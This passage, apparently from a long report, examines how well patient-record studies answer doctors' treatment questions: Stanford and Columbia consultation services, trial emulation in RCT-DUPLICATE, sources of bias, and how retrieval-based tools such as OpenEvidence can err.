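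Shah told Armitage that four of the 100 cases had appeared as separate manuscripts in respected journals, which he took as a sign of their quality. Callahan and colleagues say more cautiously that the four were presented at conferences or published in journals. At least two of their four citations are to journal supplements of the kind that print conference abstracts.

One of the four became a full article, on sleep apnoea. It found more heart, nerve and hormone complications among patients who used CPAP, a machine that keeps the airway open at night, than among those who had surgery. Surgeons prefer to operate on fit patients, so this comparison has the same possible flaw as the kidney-stone table. Peer reviewers can't rule it out because they can't see what the records left out.

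### The child with damaged nerves

One of the two rare-disease requests concerned a child with mononeuritis multiplex, which is damage to several separate nerves. The condition is very rare in children, and the doctors were planning spinal taps and scans to decide what to do.

The team found 118 patients of similar age with the diagnosis. It listed the diagnoses that most often came before and after, which included bacterial and viral infections and psychosomatic disorders. It also listed the treatments, which varied widely: steroids, antibiotics, anti-inflammatory drugs, painkillers and hormone supplements. These findings and further tests on the child led the doctors to suspect a reaction to a recent viral infection. They tried steroids, and the child improved and went home.

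Armitage's article gives a different account, in which the consultation found more than 100 similar cases which "showed children with this condition were effectively treated with a steroid", and the doctors put off the extensive tests and chose that treatment. But the analysis in the paper only described what doctors had prescribed. It did not compare how the children on steroids fared against the others. The child's recovery doesn't show that the steroid worked either, since many post-viral conditions get better without treatment.

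The consultation was still useful. The doctors learned what usually accompanies a condition they might see once in a career, and the infections on the list gave them a cause to look for. Frankovich got the same kind of help from her 98 charts.

Another consultation affected far more patients. Procalcitonin levels in the blood rise during bacterial infections, and Stanford's doctors used a value above 0.5 to help decide whether to order a blood culture before stopping antibiotics. The team analysed about 16,000 procalcitonin results and 29,000 cultures and found that a value above the cut-off was not associated with a positive culture. After further analyses, the hospital stopped using procalcitonin for that decision.

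Records suit this question fairly well, because the question is whether one test predicts another, which involves no treatment comparison. But doctors order cultures for patients who worry them, so those with low procalcitonin who had a culture anyway presumably looked ill in some other way. That would shrink the apparent difference in culture results between patients with high and low procalcitonin. This bias matters less for a rule that applies only to patients doctors are already inclined to test.

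### Twenty-seven false alarms in 137

To estimate how often their treatment comparisons were wrong, Callahan and colleagues used *negative controls*, pairs of a drug and an outcome that experts believe are unrelated. They took the pairs from two public lists and tested each one on Stanford's records as if a doctor had asked about it. Any statistically significant effect, in either direction, counted as a false positive.

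The first list had 137 pairs with enough patients, and the method found an effect in 27 of them (20%). The second had 42, and the method found an effect in 7 (17%). Chance alone should produce false positives in 5%, which is about 7 of the 137. Confounding that the matching didn't remove presumably explains most of the rest, though a few of the supposedly unrelated pairs may be related. The pairs come from research on drug safety, so the rate for the questions doctors asked could be higher or lower.

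The team had also tested its software on eight artificial datasets of 10,000 patients each, and it made no mistakes. In two of them, a single factor influenced both treatment and survival. Matching removed the distortion completely, but it could do so because that factor was in the data. These tests show that the code works, while the negative controls are the evidence for how it performs on real records.

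Callahan's slides give an earlier range of 13–22% and call these "false discoveries". The term is misleading, because a doctor who hears that a drug makes a difference wants to know how often such findings are false, and that number can be far higher than 20%. Take an illustration with invented figures. Suppose doctors request 100 comparisons, 20 of which involve a real effect, and the method detects 80% of those:

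- Real effects detected: 20 × 80% = 16
- False positives among the other 80: 80 × 20% = 16

Half of the 32 positive findings are false. In general, if a share *r* of comparisons involve a real effect, the method detects a share *d* of those, and the false-positive rate is *f*, then the false share of positive findings is (1 − *r*)*f* ÷ [(1 − *r*)*f* + *rd*]. The result depends heavily on *r*:

| Comparisons with a real effect | True positives | False positives | False share of positive findings |
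|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 8 | 18 | 69% |
| 20 of 100 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 50 of 100 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

Nobody knows which row describes the questions that doctors send in. The 80% is also a guess. Both lists include drugs with known effects, which could be used to measure how many real effects the method misses, but Callahan and colleagues used only the negative pairs for their estimate.

The service's reports on treatment effects gave doctors some warning about unrecorded confounders. According to *Delivering on-demand evidence via an informatics consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2019), they included an *E-value*, which expresses how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. For a relative risk *RR* above 1, the E-value is *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1)). A relative risk of 1.5 has an E-value of about 2.4, so the confounder would need to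 be associated with both the treatment and the outcome by a relative risk of about 2.4.

A single factor can be about that strong, as stone size was in the kidney-stone study. Large stones were 3.3 times as common among the open-surgery patients as among the others, and operations on large stones failed 2.4 times as often as operations on small ones. An E-value measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. The doctor still had to use medical judgement to decide whether such a factor existed, and the debrief was the place to do that.

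### Why agreement between databases is weak reassurance

Callahan and colleagues also repeated treatment comparisons in the claims databases. They counted two results as agreeing if both were significant in the same direction or neither was significant. Results from Stanford's records agreed with those from Optum on 40 of 59 outcomes (68%) and with those from MarketScan on 39 of 53 (74%). Shah told Armitage that the team "essentially did two consultations for every inquiry", but the outcomes compared in the paper came from 33 consultations for Optum and 22 for MarketScan.

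The paper defends the method on the grounds that this agreement is similar to the rate at which randomised trials agree with each other, which it gives as 67–87%. That range comes from a conference presentation, Ryan and Hripcsak's *A journey toward real-world evidence for regulatory decision-making* (2019). Even if the range is accurate, the comparison doesn't justify the method.

If two trials of a drug that works each have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, both will detect it 64% of the time and both will miss it 4% of the time, so they will agree 68% of the time. Two databases will also agree 68% of the time about a drug that does nothing if the same confounding gives each an 80% chance of a significant result in the same wrong direction. Nearly all the agreement is on the right answer for the trials but on the wrong answer for the databases.

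Shared confounding is likely, because doctors in different places choose treatments for similar reasons. If surgeons everywhere reserve open surgery for large stones, every hospital's records will favour keyhole surgery. Two trials that assign treatment at random don't share this bias, so their disagreements come mostly from luck and differences between their patients.

Agreement between databases helps rule out some errors, because a wrong code in one hospital's system or a chance result in a small cohort is unlikely to recur in a national claims database. The 68% figure may also understate how repeatable the results are, since a small and a large database can give the same estimate and still count as disagreeing if the result is statistically significant only in the large one. But the figure measures only repeatability, and checking whether the answers are true requires comparing them with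 trials of the same question.

### Columbia's 29 questions

After Gombar and colleagues published their case for the service, Shah asked on the OHDSI forum whether its community could support one at every academic medical centre. OHDSI is an international network that shares tools for studying health records. Anna Ostropolets replied that she hoped Columbia University would be among the first. Columbia's Data Consult Service began the same year. *Data Consult Service* (Ostropolets, Zachariah and colleagues, 2021) reports on its first 29 questions, which came from 22 clinicians.

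They collected questions by email, in meetings and by joining doctors on ward rounds. Only six of the 29 questions concerned a particular patient under treatment at the time, and most of those came from the rounds. One doctor wanted to know how often a rare bacterium, *Kocuria marina*, turns up in cultures. Seventeen were about a type of patient the doctors saw repeatedly, and six were really research projects.

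The team had answered, or was still working on, 24 of the 29 (83%). It couldn't answer the other five because the data were missing from the coded part of the record. Reports of heart ultrasounds and blood cultures, for instance, existed only as text that nobody had converted. Stanford also completed 83% of its requests, and missing coded data was part of the reason it couldn't complete the rest.

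The Columbia team wrote more openly about the questions it could attempt but not answer well. Blood clots in the deep veins looked implausibly rare in the coded data. Hospitals recorded a clot inside a heart stent under a catch-all code for device complications. The stomach drug famotidine is sold without prescription, so the records missed many of the people who took it. Ostropolets and colleagues found that defining the patients was a bigger constraint than search time, although earlier work on such services had stressed the need for a fast search engine.

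Their checks were stricter in one respect. For each comparison, the team ran 15 to 100 negative and positive controls and used the results to adjust the p-value and confidence interval, so a method prone to false alarms on that question needed stronger evidence to show an effect. The team then decided whether the result was fit to deliver. One question compared warfarin with newer anticoagulants in patients with end-stage kidney disease. The two groups were so different that no matching could balance them, so the team could not produce a reliable estimate.

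Doctors gave feedback on 22 of the questions. For 20 of these, the answer matched what the doctor already believed, and the doctor said they would use it. For the other two it didn't match, and the doctors said they would not change their practice. These are only two cases, and the doctors may have been right. When an effect seems unlikely beforehand, most positive findings are false, as the top row of the table above shows. But if doctors accept only the answers they expect, a service like this will make them more confident without changing much of what they do.

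### From research project to company

Saurabh Gombar and Nigam Shah founded Atropos Health with Brigham Hyde in late 2020, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Atropos Health Gets Series A Funding, Names CEO*. Atropos licensed the technology from Stanford, and Stanford's hospitals began getting the service through the company in 2021. The company called its report a "Prognostogram" and sold it to doctors as a second opinion backed by data.

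By the time the results of the first 100 requests appeared in September 2021, one of the paper's two lead authors and its senior author had founded a business on the method. Armitage's article mentions that Atropos holds the licence but not that Shah and Gombar started the company. Their financial interest is a reason to want an independent evaluation, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the paper plainly reports its own false-positive rate.

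Aguilar (2024) reported in STAT that Atropos had raised $33 million, including money from the investment arms of the drug distributor McKesson and the drug maker Merck. It was selling subscriptions to whole institutions, and its users included the Mayo Clinic and Janssen Pharmaceuticals. Atropos Health (2025) said that by April 2025 Stanford's clinicians were using both a version of the original service, which returns answers in under 48 hours, and ChatRWD, which runs a study in minutes without the interview.

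### The missing measurement

The first open question listed at the end of Callahan's 2019 talk was "Does having such a consult service change patient outcomes?" Two years later, the paper on the first 100 requests still left this to future studies that would follow patients forward in time at several hospitals. Neither the Stanford paper nor the Columbia one compares patients whose doctors received a report with similar patients whose doctors did not.

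A British feasibility study, *An Informatics Consult approach for generating clinical evidence for treatment decisions*, examined a single question, whether warfarin helps people with both an irregular heartbeat and liver cirrhosis. Most clinicians surveyed for the study wanted access to such a service, but the paper again lists the effect on decisions as something still to evaluate. The pilot that Atropos and Stanford announced in April 2025 was to measure doctors' satisfaction, the time they saved and their use of the evidence in treatment decisions, but its announced aims did not mention patients' health.

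One obstacle to testing the service in a trial is the number of requests it would need. Suppose a trial randomly assigned half the requests to receive a report, 20% of patients would normally do badly, and a changed decision cut this to 10%. Only 12% of completed consultations at Stanford changed care, so the two groups would differ by about 1.2 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 34,000 requests. The team would have to answer half of them, which would take about 16 years at 20 a week.

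An automatic tool for common diseases would be much easier to test. IBM and Atrius Health, a large medical group in Massachusetts, built one. *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* (Ng, Kartoun and colleagues, 2021) describes their system for high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and high cholesterol. The system is closer to the original Green Button than Stanford's service was, because the doctor gets an answer within seconds, inside the patient's record, with no expert in between.

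The system starts from past visits at which a patient's disease was not under control. For one patient with high blood pressure, it began with about 733,000 such visits and kept the 130,000 where the patient was taking the same drugs and had the same key characteristics. It then ranked these by similarity and kept the closest 15,000. The similarity measure is related to the one in Stanford's simple matching, but the software learned its weights from which patients later came under control. Finally, it grouped the visits by what the doctor did next and displayed the share of patients in each group whose blood pressure was under control at a later reading.

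The retrospective results look strong. Ng and colleagues found that at 75% of the blood-pressure visits, 74% of the diabetes visits and 85% of the cholesterol visits, at least one option had significantly better results than leaving the drugs unchanged. Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Precision population analytics*, estimated that if doctors had always chosen the option that worked best for similar patients, 65.1% of the blood-pressure cases would have come under control instead of 48.0%.

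These estimates of what would have happened assume that the drugs caused the better results. But doctors may be more willing to add a drug for patients who reliably take the ones they already have. The records also didn't include doses, so doubling a dose looks like no change in treatment.

The rule for timing the outcome was also uneven. If the doctor left the drugs unchanged, the outcome could be a blood-pressure reading from the next day, but if the doctor changed them, the reading had to be at least 14 days later. Someone with high blood pressure today is quite likely to have it tomorrow, so the rule biases the comparison in favour of changing the treatment.

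Primary care doctors used the blood-pressure and diabetes versions of the tool during visits in a pilot. Ng and colleagues report that the doctors understood the display correctly, but they don't report whether patients' blood pressure or blood sugar improved. They write that the tool still needs a prospective evaluation. A group the size of Atrius could run that trial. Detecting a rise in blood-pressure control from 48% to 53% would require about 1,600 patients in each arm, and somewhat more to allow for patients who share a doctor.

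## Testing record studies against randomised trials

Researchers can check whether a record study gives the right answer by using patient records to study a question that a randomised trial has already answered. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that did this for 32 drug trials. The US Food and Drug Administration paid for the work, and the analysis ran on software from Aetion, a company that Schneeweiss advises.

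### How to copy a trial

*Target-trial emulation* means specifying the randomised trial that would answer a question and then analysing records as if they came from that trial. In RCT-DUPLICATE the trials already existed, and the team took each one through the same steps:

1. Write down the trial's PICOT: its entry rules, its two treatments, its outcome and its length of follow-up.
2. Find the nearest equivalent of each in three databases of US insurance claims.
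3. Start following each patient when they first collect one of the two drugs.
4. Match the two groups on more than 100 recorded characteristics. Continue only if the groups are well balanced and large enough to give at least the trial's statistical power.
5. Publish the full plan in a public registry before comparing any outcomes between the treatments.
6. Run the analysis and compare its result with the trial's.

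Insurance claims don't record placebos, so for the ten placebo-controlled trials the team used a comparison group of patients starting another drug that should not affect the outcome. One of these trials was LEADER, which tested the diabetes drug liraglutide. The trial's *hazard ratio*, which is the rate of an outcome over time in one group divided by the rate in the other, was 0.87 for serious heart problems and strokes. The raw comparison in the claims data gave 0.57, an implausibly large benefit. Matching brought it to 0.82, close to the trial's result.

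### Why the starting day matters

The third step prevents an error called *immortal time bias*. Suppose 1,000 people leave hospital after a heart attack and 200 of them die within six months. Half of the 800 survivors then start a drug that does nothing. Over the next six months, 80 people die in each group of 400. An analyst who sorts patients by whether they took the drug at any point in the year will find:

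- Took the drug: 80 deaths among 400 people (20%)
- Never took it: 280 deaths among 600 people (47%)

The relative risk of death is 0.43 even though the drug has no effect. Patients had to survive six months to start the drug, so all 200 deaths before then are counted in the untreated group. Those six months are called "immortal" time. Matching patients on their condition at discharge would not remove the bias, since the two groups could have been identical on that day. Starting follow-up at six months for both groups does remove it, giving 80 deaths among 400 patients in each group.

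*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review by a different Wang, cites an earlier survey that found this bias in 57% of observational studies. The review also describes a Swedish study that copied IDEAL, a trial of early against late dialysis. With follow-up timed correctly, the study gave hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial. Conventional analyses with timing errors reversed the association.

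### Results for the 32 trials

To measure agreement, Wang and Schneeweiss calculated the *correlation* between the effects in the records and those in the trials. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean no relation. They also checked whether both studies in each pair gave the same result for statistical significance, and whether the record study's estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. Finally, they divided the difference between the two estimates by its standard error. If the result is between −1.96 and 1.96, the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

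| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 copied closely | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same verdict on significance, fully or partly | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Same verdict on significance, fully | 56% | 75% | 38% |
| Record estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The correlations are the least reliable of these figures. Wang and Schneeweiss found that removing one or two outlying pairs could change the overall correlation to anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86. Much of the correlation depends on RECORD1, a trial of an anticoagulant after hip replacement, which had by far the largest effect (a hazard ratio of 0.25 in the trial and 0.17 in the records). Recalculating from the published estimates without RECORD1 gives about 0.53 overall and 0.68 for the closely copied trials. Part of that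 drop is expected, because the remaining effects are so similar that chance errors obscure the differences between them.

Some pairs of studies classed as partly agreeing had very different results. In EINSTEIN PE, a trial of an anticoagulant for clots in the lung, the hazard ratio was 1.12 and the conclusion was that the new drug was no worse than standard treatment. The hazard ratio in the record study was 0.67, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.80. A doctor who saw only the record study would have thought the drug prevented a third of further clots. The pair counts as a partial agreement because a drug that looks better than standard treatment also meets the test for being no worse.

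The spread of the differences may be the most useful figure for a doctor. The records and the trials differed very little on average, but for about 95% of pairs the ratio between the two hazard ratios would lie between roughly 0.68 and 1.48. Errors in opposite directions cancel out over 32 trials, so the small average difference doesn't show that the answer to a doctor's single question is accurate.

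### Trials that the records could not copy

Wang and Schneeweiss counted a trial as closely copied if the records could represent its comparator and outcome reasonably well and it had none of four features:

- Treatment began in hospital.
- A trial period before randomisation selected people who responded well to one of the treatments.
- Patients had to stop their usual medicines on entry.
- The drug's effect took a long time to appear.

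Each of these can make the record study answer a different question from the trial. For example, claims don't list the drugs given in hospital, so when the team copied three trials of drugs for heart patients, it could follow people only from their first pharmacy collection after discharge. By then some patients had died, and part of the drugs' early benefit had already occurred.

The worst disagreement was over IMPACT, a trial comparing a three-drug inhaler with a two-drug one in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Flare-ups were 15% less frequent on the three-drug inhaler in the trial, but 13% more frequent in the records, and both results were statistically significant. The records may be misleading because doctors tend to prescribe three drugs to sicker patients, and matching may not have removed that difference. But the trial may overstate the third drug's benefit in ordinary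 care, because patients entering it had to give up their usual inhalers, which can itself cause flare-ups. Wang and Schneeweiss consider such explanations hard to separate.

They defined close and loose copies only after doing the emulations, so the better results in the close group needed testing on other trials. Wang and colleagues have since applied the same criteria to 106 pairs from 49 studies, 29 of them from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 close copies. In 59% of all pairs, the record estimate was within 20% of the trial's.

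This supports the idea that copying a trial closely helps, but it doesn't tell a doctor which answers to trust. In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, Heyard and colleagues traced much of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE to three features: starting treatment in hospital, stopping usual medicines and delayed effects. In Wang and colleagues' larger set, the best statistical model of such features accounted for only about 10% of the variation in agreement.

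### How many trials can be copied at all

The RCT-DUPLICATE team chose trials that looked feasible to emulate with claims data. The data had to contain the drugs, the outcome, the main entry rules and the important confounders, and enough patients had to remain after matching. Wang and Schneeweiss call the 32 trials a "highly selected, nonrepresentative sample". This selection probably makes the method look more reliable than it is. The sample would not have included a trial of a treatment whose main confounder is a scan result, for example.

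Bartlett, Dhruva and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Using Real-World Data to Replicate Clinical Trial Evidence*, judged that only 33 of 220 trials (15%) could potentially be replicated using existing claims or health records, so the choice of trials to replicate has to be selective.

The Stanford and Columbia services, by contrast, completed or took on 83% of the questions doctors sent them. Some of that gap is harmless, because many of the questions were requests for a count, and because doctors ask mostly about drugs already in use, whereas a trial may test something that no insurer has yet paid for. But a service can return a number where a careful researcher emulating a trial would have stopped. The Columbia team did stop in one case, a comparison of anticoagulants in kidney patients.

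Publication bias may also have affected which pairs Wang and colleagues reviewed. Only 35% of the 49 studies had a publicly registered plan, and researchers may have been less inclined to publish an emulation that did not reproduce the trial's result.

### When the record study came first

Most analysts who emulate a trial already know its result, and even an honest one may keep adjusting a definition until the answer looks right. Registering the analysis plan limits this, and predicting the result of a trial that is still running avoids it. RCT-DUPLICATE made two such predictions before the results were public. For CAROLINA, a trial of two diabetes drugs, the records gave a hazard ratio of 0.91 and the trial gave 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, a trial of two prostate cancer drugs, the records gave 1.35 and the trial gave 1.28, but the trial's confidence interval (0.59 to 2.79) was so wide that nearly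 any prediction would have agreed with it.

*Agreement of treatment effects for mortality from routinely collected data* (Hemkens and colleagues, 2016) compared treatments' effects on deaths in 16 record studies with the effects found in later trials. Each record study came out before any trial of the same question. For five of the 16 questions, the record study and the trials found effects in opposite directions. Overall, the record studies' estimates were 31% more favourable to the treatments than the trials' estimates (ratio 1.31, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.65).

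The 31% depends on which treatment is named first in each comparison. When a study compares two active treatments, either can come first, so Hemkens and colleagues flipped results where necessary to make every record study favour the treatment named first. Franklin, Dejene and colleagues (2017), in *A Bias in the Evaluation of Bias*, showed that this makes record studies appear to exaggerate benefits even when they don't. Suppose two operations are equally safe, and by chance one record study gives a relative risk of 0.8 and another gives 1.25. Flipping the second result turns it into 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. Later trials average 1.0, so both record studies appear to have overstated a benefit by a ratio of 1.0 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

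Franklin and colleagues, some of whom later worked on RCT-DUPLICATE, flipped the pairs according to the trials' results instead, and the ratio fell to 0.98 (0.78 to 1.23). They also used the original method to compare the first trial of each question with later trials. The ratio was 1.46, which would mean that early trials were even more biased than record studies. The BMJ, which had published the survey, printed a correction in August 2018 and a commentary on the dispute, Sterne's *Does the selective inversion approach demonstrate bias in the results of studies* (2018).

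The criticism of the 31% is sound, but 0.98 is probably too low, because flipping by the trials' results introduces the same error in the opposite direction. The data are also limited. Even for the question with the most precise answer, the interval for the ratio ran from 0.88 to 2.43. And some of the 16 record studies had immortal time bias, as the epidemiologist Samy Suissa pointed out, so the survey tested record studies as researchers actually did them, including flawed ones.

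### Nine teams and one cohort

All these comparisons start with someone turning a written description into a cohort. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) tested how reliably experts do this. They took a published study of patients with diabetes and chronic lung disease, which compared flare-ups of the lung disease in people who did and didn't add a GLP-1 drug to their treatment. The published study's methods section was unusually complete, with flow charts and a timeline.

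They built a master version of the GLP-1 cohort with Albogami, who had led the original study. Its ten entry rules selected 6,196 of the 570,664 patients who had started a GLP-1 drug. Then 54 volunteers in nine teams spent a day rebuilding the cohort from the published text. Each team had someone who knew the software and an epidemiologist or clinician. The organisers supplied the lists of diagnosis and drug codes, so the teams had to work out only the logic that connected them.

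The nine cohorts ranged from 2,159 to 63,619 patients. Ostropolets and colleagues measured overlap as the number of people in both the team's cohort and the master, divided by the number in either. The median was 9.4%, the best team reached 35.4%, and one team had no overlap. The teams agreed with each other about as poorly. Yet all nine were confident that they had translated the paper correctly, according to *OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge* (Ostropolets, 2022), a slide presentation to the network that hosted the experiment.

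Every team got the age limit and the year of prior records right. Most of the trouble came from rules that combined several conditions. One sentence required at least one inpatient or two outpatient visits for diabetes and lung disease, identified by diagnoses or by drugs dispensed. The teams had to decide:

- whether both diseases had to appear at the same visit
- whether a drug alone could stand in for a diagnosis
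- whether the day the patient started the GLP-1 drug counted

Only 7.8% of people starting a GLP-1 drug met the master version's lung-disease rule, so a looser reading could let in many more patients. The master version required only one diabetes diagnosis of any kind, which a reader could hardly have inferred from that sentence. Even the article about the experiment states the visit rule inconsistently, once as one inpatient or two outpatient visits and once as one outpatient or two inpatient visits.

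The experiment covered one study and one day's work, and the teams didn't estimate the drug's effect. Different cohorts can give similar hazard ratios, so nobody knows how far the nine estimates would have diverged. But most of the teams' cohorts differed noticeably from the master in at least five patient characteristics, including how many people had asthma. In ordinary work the teams would also have had to choose the codes, which would have added more variation.

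Ostropolets and colleagues conclude that researchers should have to publish their code, because prose cannot specify such rules without ambiguity. Published code would let others rerun a study exactly, but it would help less with judging whether the study was sensible. *Reproducibility of real world evidence studies using clinical practice data* notes that selecting a cohort can take thousands of lines of code, and that it is hard to work out from the code what the researchers meant to do.

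### Whether records can replace trials

Four Oxford researchers who run large trials make the best-known case against replacing trials with record studies, in *The Magic of Randomization versus the Myth of Real-World Evidence* (Collins, Bowman and colleagues, 2020). They accept that records can reveal very large effects, such as insulin's benefit in a diabetic emergency, and rare harms that a drug makes many times more likely. They don't trust records for effects smaller than a doubling or halving of risk, because confounding can easily be that large.

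Their main example is a study of the whole Danish population, in which people taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, had a 15% lower risk of dying from cancer. The confidence interval was narrow (13% to 18%), and the result held after adjustment for the known confounders. But in randomised trials that included more than 10,000 cancer cases, statins had no apparent effect on the disease. The Danish records also failed to show that statins prevent deaths from heart disease. Before adjustment, these deaths were about a quarter more common among people taking statins, presumably because doctors prescribed the drugs to people at high risk. Adjustment reduced the excess but did not reveal the benefit.

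RCT-DUPLICATE tests the range of effects that worries Collins and colleagues, since 29 of the 31 trials that reported a ratio had effects smaller than a doubling or halving. The spread of its results gives their rule of thumb some support. If a record study gives a hazard ratio of 0.85, a trial of the same question could plausibly give anything from 0.58 to 1.26, so the doctor has learned little. If the records give 0.50, the range is 0.34 to 0.74, and the treatment probably does help. These ranges come from carefully chosen trials and would be wider for most questions.

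Researchers who work with records reply that many questions will never be tested in a trial. Wang and Schneeweiss mention combinations of drugs from different manufacturers, which neither company has a reason to test, and patients older or younger than those in trials. Eichler, Pignatti and colleagues point out in *Randomized Controlled Trials Versus Real World Evidence: Neither Magic Nor Myth* (2020) that a sizable share of new medicines is for rare diseases. Trials also disagree with one another. Wang and Schneeweiss cite a survey in which 35% of reanalyses of trial data reached a different conclusion from the original.

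Collins and colleagues argue that trial results can still help patients whom trials leave out, because a treatment's proportional effect is usually similar in different kinds of patient, even when their risks differ. A doctor can therefore multiply the proportional effect from a trial by the patient's own risk, taken from the records. This would have been a good use of Frankovich's count of clots if trials in other patients had measured how well the anticoagulant worked. The method doesn't help when no trial has compared the treatments in anyone, or when there is reason to think the proportional effect is different in the patient being treated.

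They also think trials have become needlessly slow and expensive, and would use electronic records to find participants and follow them up. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Wang and Schneeweiss write that database studies "are not a substitute for RCTs". They differ mainly over what to do when no trial exists and the likely effect is modest. For a health system, a new trial is the better answer. A doctor who has to choose a drug this week can't wait for one, and has to decide how much weight to give weak evidence from records. It deserves less than its confidence interval suggests, since confounding may remain. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* pools 29 reviews and finds little difference between record studies and trials on average, but in 17.6% of comparisons the two differed significantly and pointed in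 opposite directions.

### When years of design become minutes

The 27 researchers credited in RCT-DUPLICATE did its emulations between 2017 and 2022, and each time they had a finished trial protocol to copy. A doctor with a new question has no protocol, so whoever runs the study must also design the trial it is meant to imitate. A service that returns a study in minutes can't assume its results will agree with trials as closely as RCT-DUPLICATE's did. The closest figures for quicker work come from Stanford's service, which still typically took five days. Its negative controls gave false positives in 17–20% of tests.

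Some of the safeguards could be automated. Software can start every patient's follow-up on the day of the first prescription, check whether the groups are balanced, and stop if they aren't. It may do this more consistently than a hurried analyst, and it can save the exact code for every study.

Registration is harder to keep when a doctor can change a definition and rerun the study in minutes. The doctor can keep doing this until the answer looks right, without meaning to cheat. One protection would be to show every version the doctor ran, not just the last.

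An automatic check against outcomes with a known answer would not catch every bad result. The RCT-DUPLICATE team ran 35 such checks, and 83% came out as expected. But three of the four emulations whose results differed most from their trials' results, including the emulation of IMPACT, passed their checks. The IMPACT check used pneumonia, which the two inhalers should have affected equally and did, so it did not reveal whatever distorted the comparison of flare-ups.

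A language model takes over the step of turning words into a cohort, and its errors in choosing phenotypes are a separate problem. Even a model that made no outright mistakes would have to resolve the ambiguity that divided the nine teams, and with less information, because a doctor's typed question is far shorter than a methods section. The model has to pick one reading, and if it doesn't list the choices it made and the number of patients each one removed, the doctor can't tell that other readings were possible.

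## OpenEvidence: answering clinical questions from the published literature

OpenEvidence searches for published studies, and a language model summarises them in a few paragraphs with linked citations. It doesn't analyse groups of patient records, so it doesn't have to turn a doctor's words into a cohort. The company launched in 2022, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. Licensed American clinicians use the service free because advertising pays for it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The published studies may have the same faults as any study of patient records, and the search and the summary can add more errors.

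### One question from start to finish

In June 2026 someone asked OpenEvidence roughly this: "Does statin use influence cognitive decline patterns in older adults?" The question, lightly reworded for privacy, is among the samples printed by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Suppose the doctor was treating an 84-year-old woman with early memory trouble and was wondering whether to stop her statin. Products differ in the details, but a RAG system typically works like this:

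1. **Query.** The software turns the question into search terms and adds synonyms, such as "dementia" and the names of individual statins.
2. **Search.** The company has already split its library into short passages and indexed them. The system picks out perhaps a few hundred that share the question's words or are close to it in meaning.
3. **Ranking.** A slower and more careful model scores those passages against the question and keeps the best ten or so.
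4. **Drafting.** The language model receives the question and the ten passages, with an instruction to answer from them.
5. **Citation.** The software links each statement in the answer to a source.

To compare meanings, a model converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts on the same subject get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the lists, read as vectors, point in the same direction. Because this mostly measures whether two texts share a subject, "statins slow cognitive decline" and "statins do not slow cognitive decline" score as similar, and a letter to the editor can score as high as a large trial.

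EMARKETER puts OpenEvidence's library at 35 million peer-reviewed pieces. A company announcement in MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone* lists the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the Cochrane Library among the library's licensed sources.

### Where each step can fail

The first failure can happen before the search. The doctor wanted to know about stopping a statin in a woman whose memory was already failing, but typed a general question about statin use. A trial of *starting* statins in healthy people would answer that question but provide little evidence about whether she should stop.

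The search may also miss the right study or rank it too low. Suppose the index holds 200 relevant papers, 190 observational studies and ten trials, and the ranking ignores study design. If ten papers reach the model, there is a 59% chance that none of them is a trial. The model would then summarise ten observational studies, perhaps accurately. But doctors often stop statins in patients who are declining, so the people still taking them in those studies look sharper, whatever the drug does.

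A search can also return outdated or unreliable sources. Another sample question is whether repeating a pneumococcal vaccine after five years fits current recommendations. An old vaccine schedule would match that question even if the recommendations had since changed. An index can remove a paper when the journal retracts it, but a review that pooled the paper's data before the retraction usually stays in the index with no warning.

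A citation can be real and still not support the sentence it follows. Feng and colleagues show two AI answers to a question about yearly blood tests after weight-loss surgery. Both attribute their schedule to the American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery, but one lists tests every six months in the second year and the other lists them once a year. The society may have issued both schedules at different times. If not, one answer is wrong about what the society recommended, and a doctor would have to open the guideline to find out which.

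Even a correct summary of a good trial may not apply to the patient. If the participants were in their sixties and had normal memory, a finding that statins had no effect on memory may not hold for an 84-year-old woman whose memory is declining.

In all these cases the doctor sees a fluent answer with working links. The errors also accumulate. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time, independently, all four succeed only 66% of the time.

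Current systems seem especially poor at finding evidence that fits the case and at turning it into a recommendation. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scored ten systems, including OpenEvidence and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at successive stages of realistic cases. The average score was 0.770 for identifying the clinical information, 0.165 for matching evidence to the case, 0.366 for applying it and 0.160 for the final recommendation. OpenEvidence scored highest at applying evidence, with 0.702. Baichuan-M4 scored highest at matching, but with only 0.344. No system scored above 0.25 for its recommendation, though all ten scored above 0.96 on the benchmark's separate measure of safety.

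### Ten questions a week

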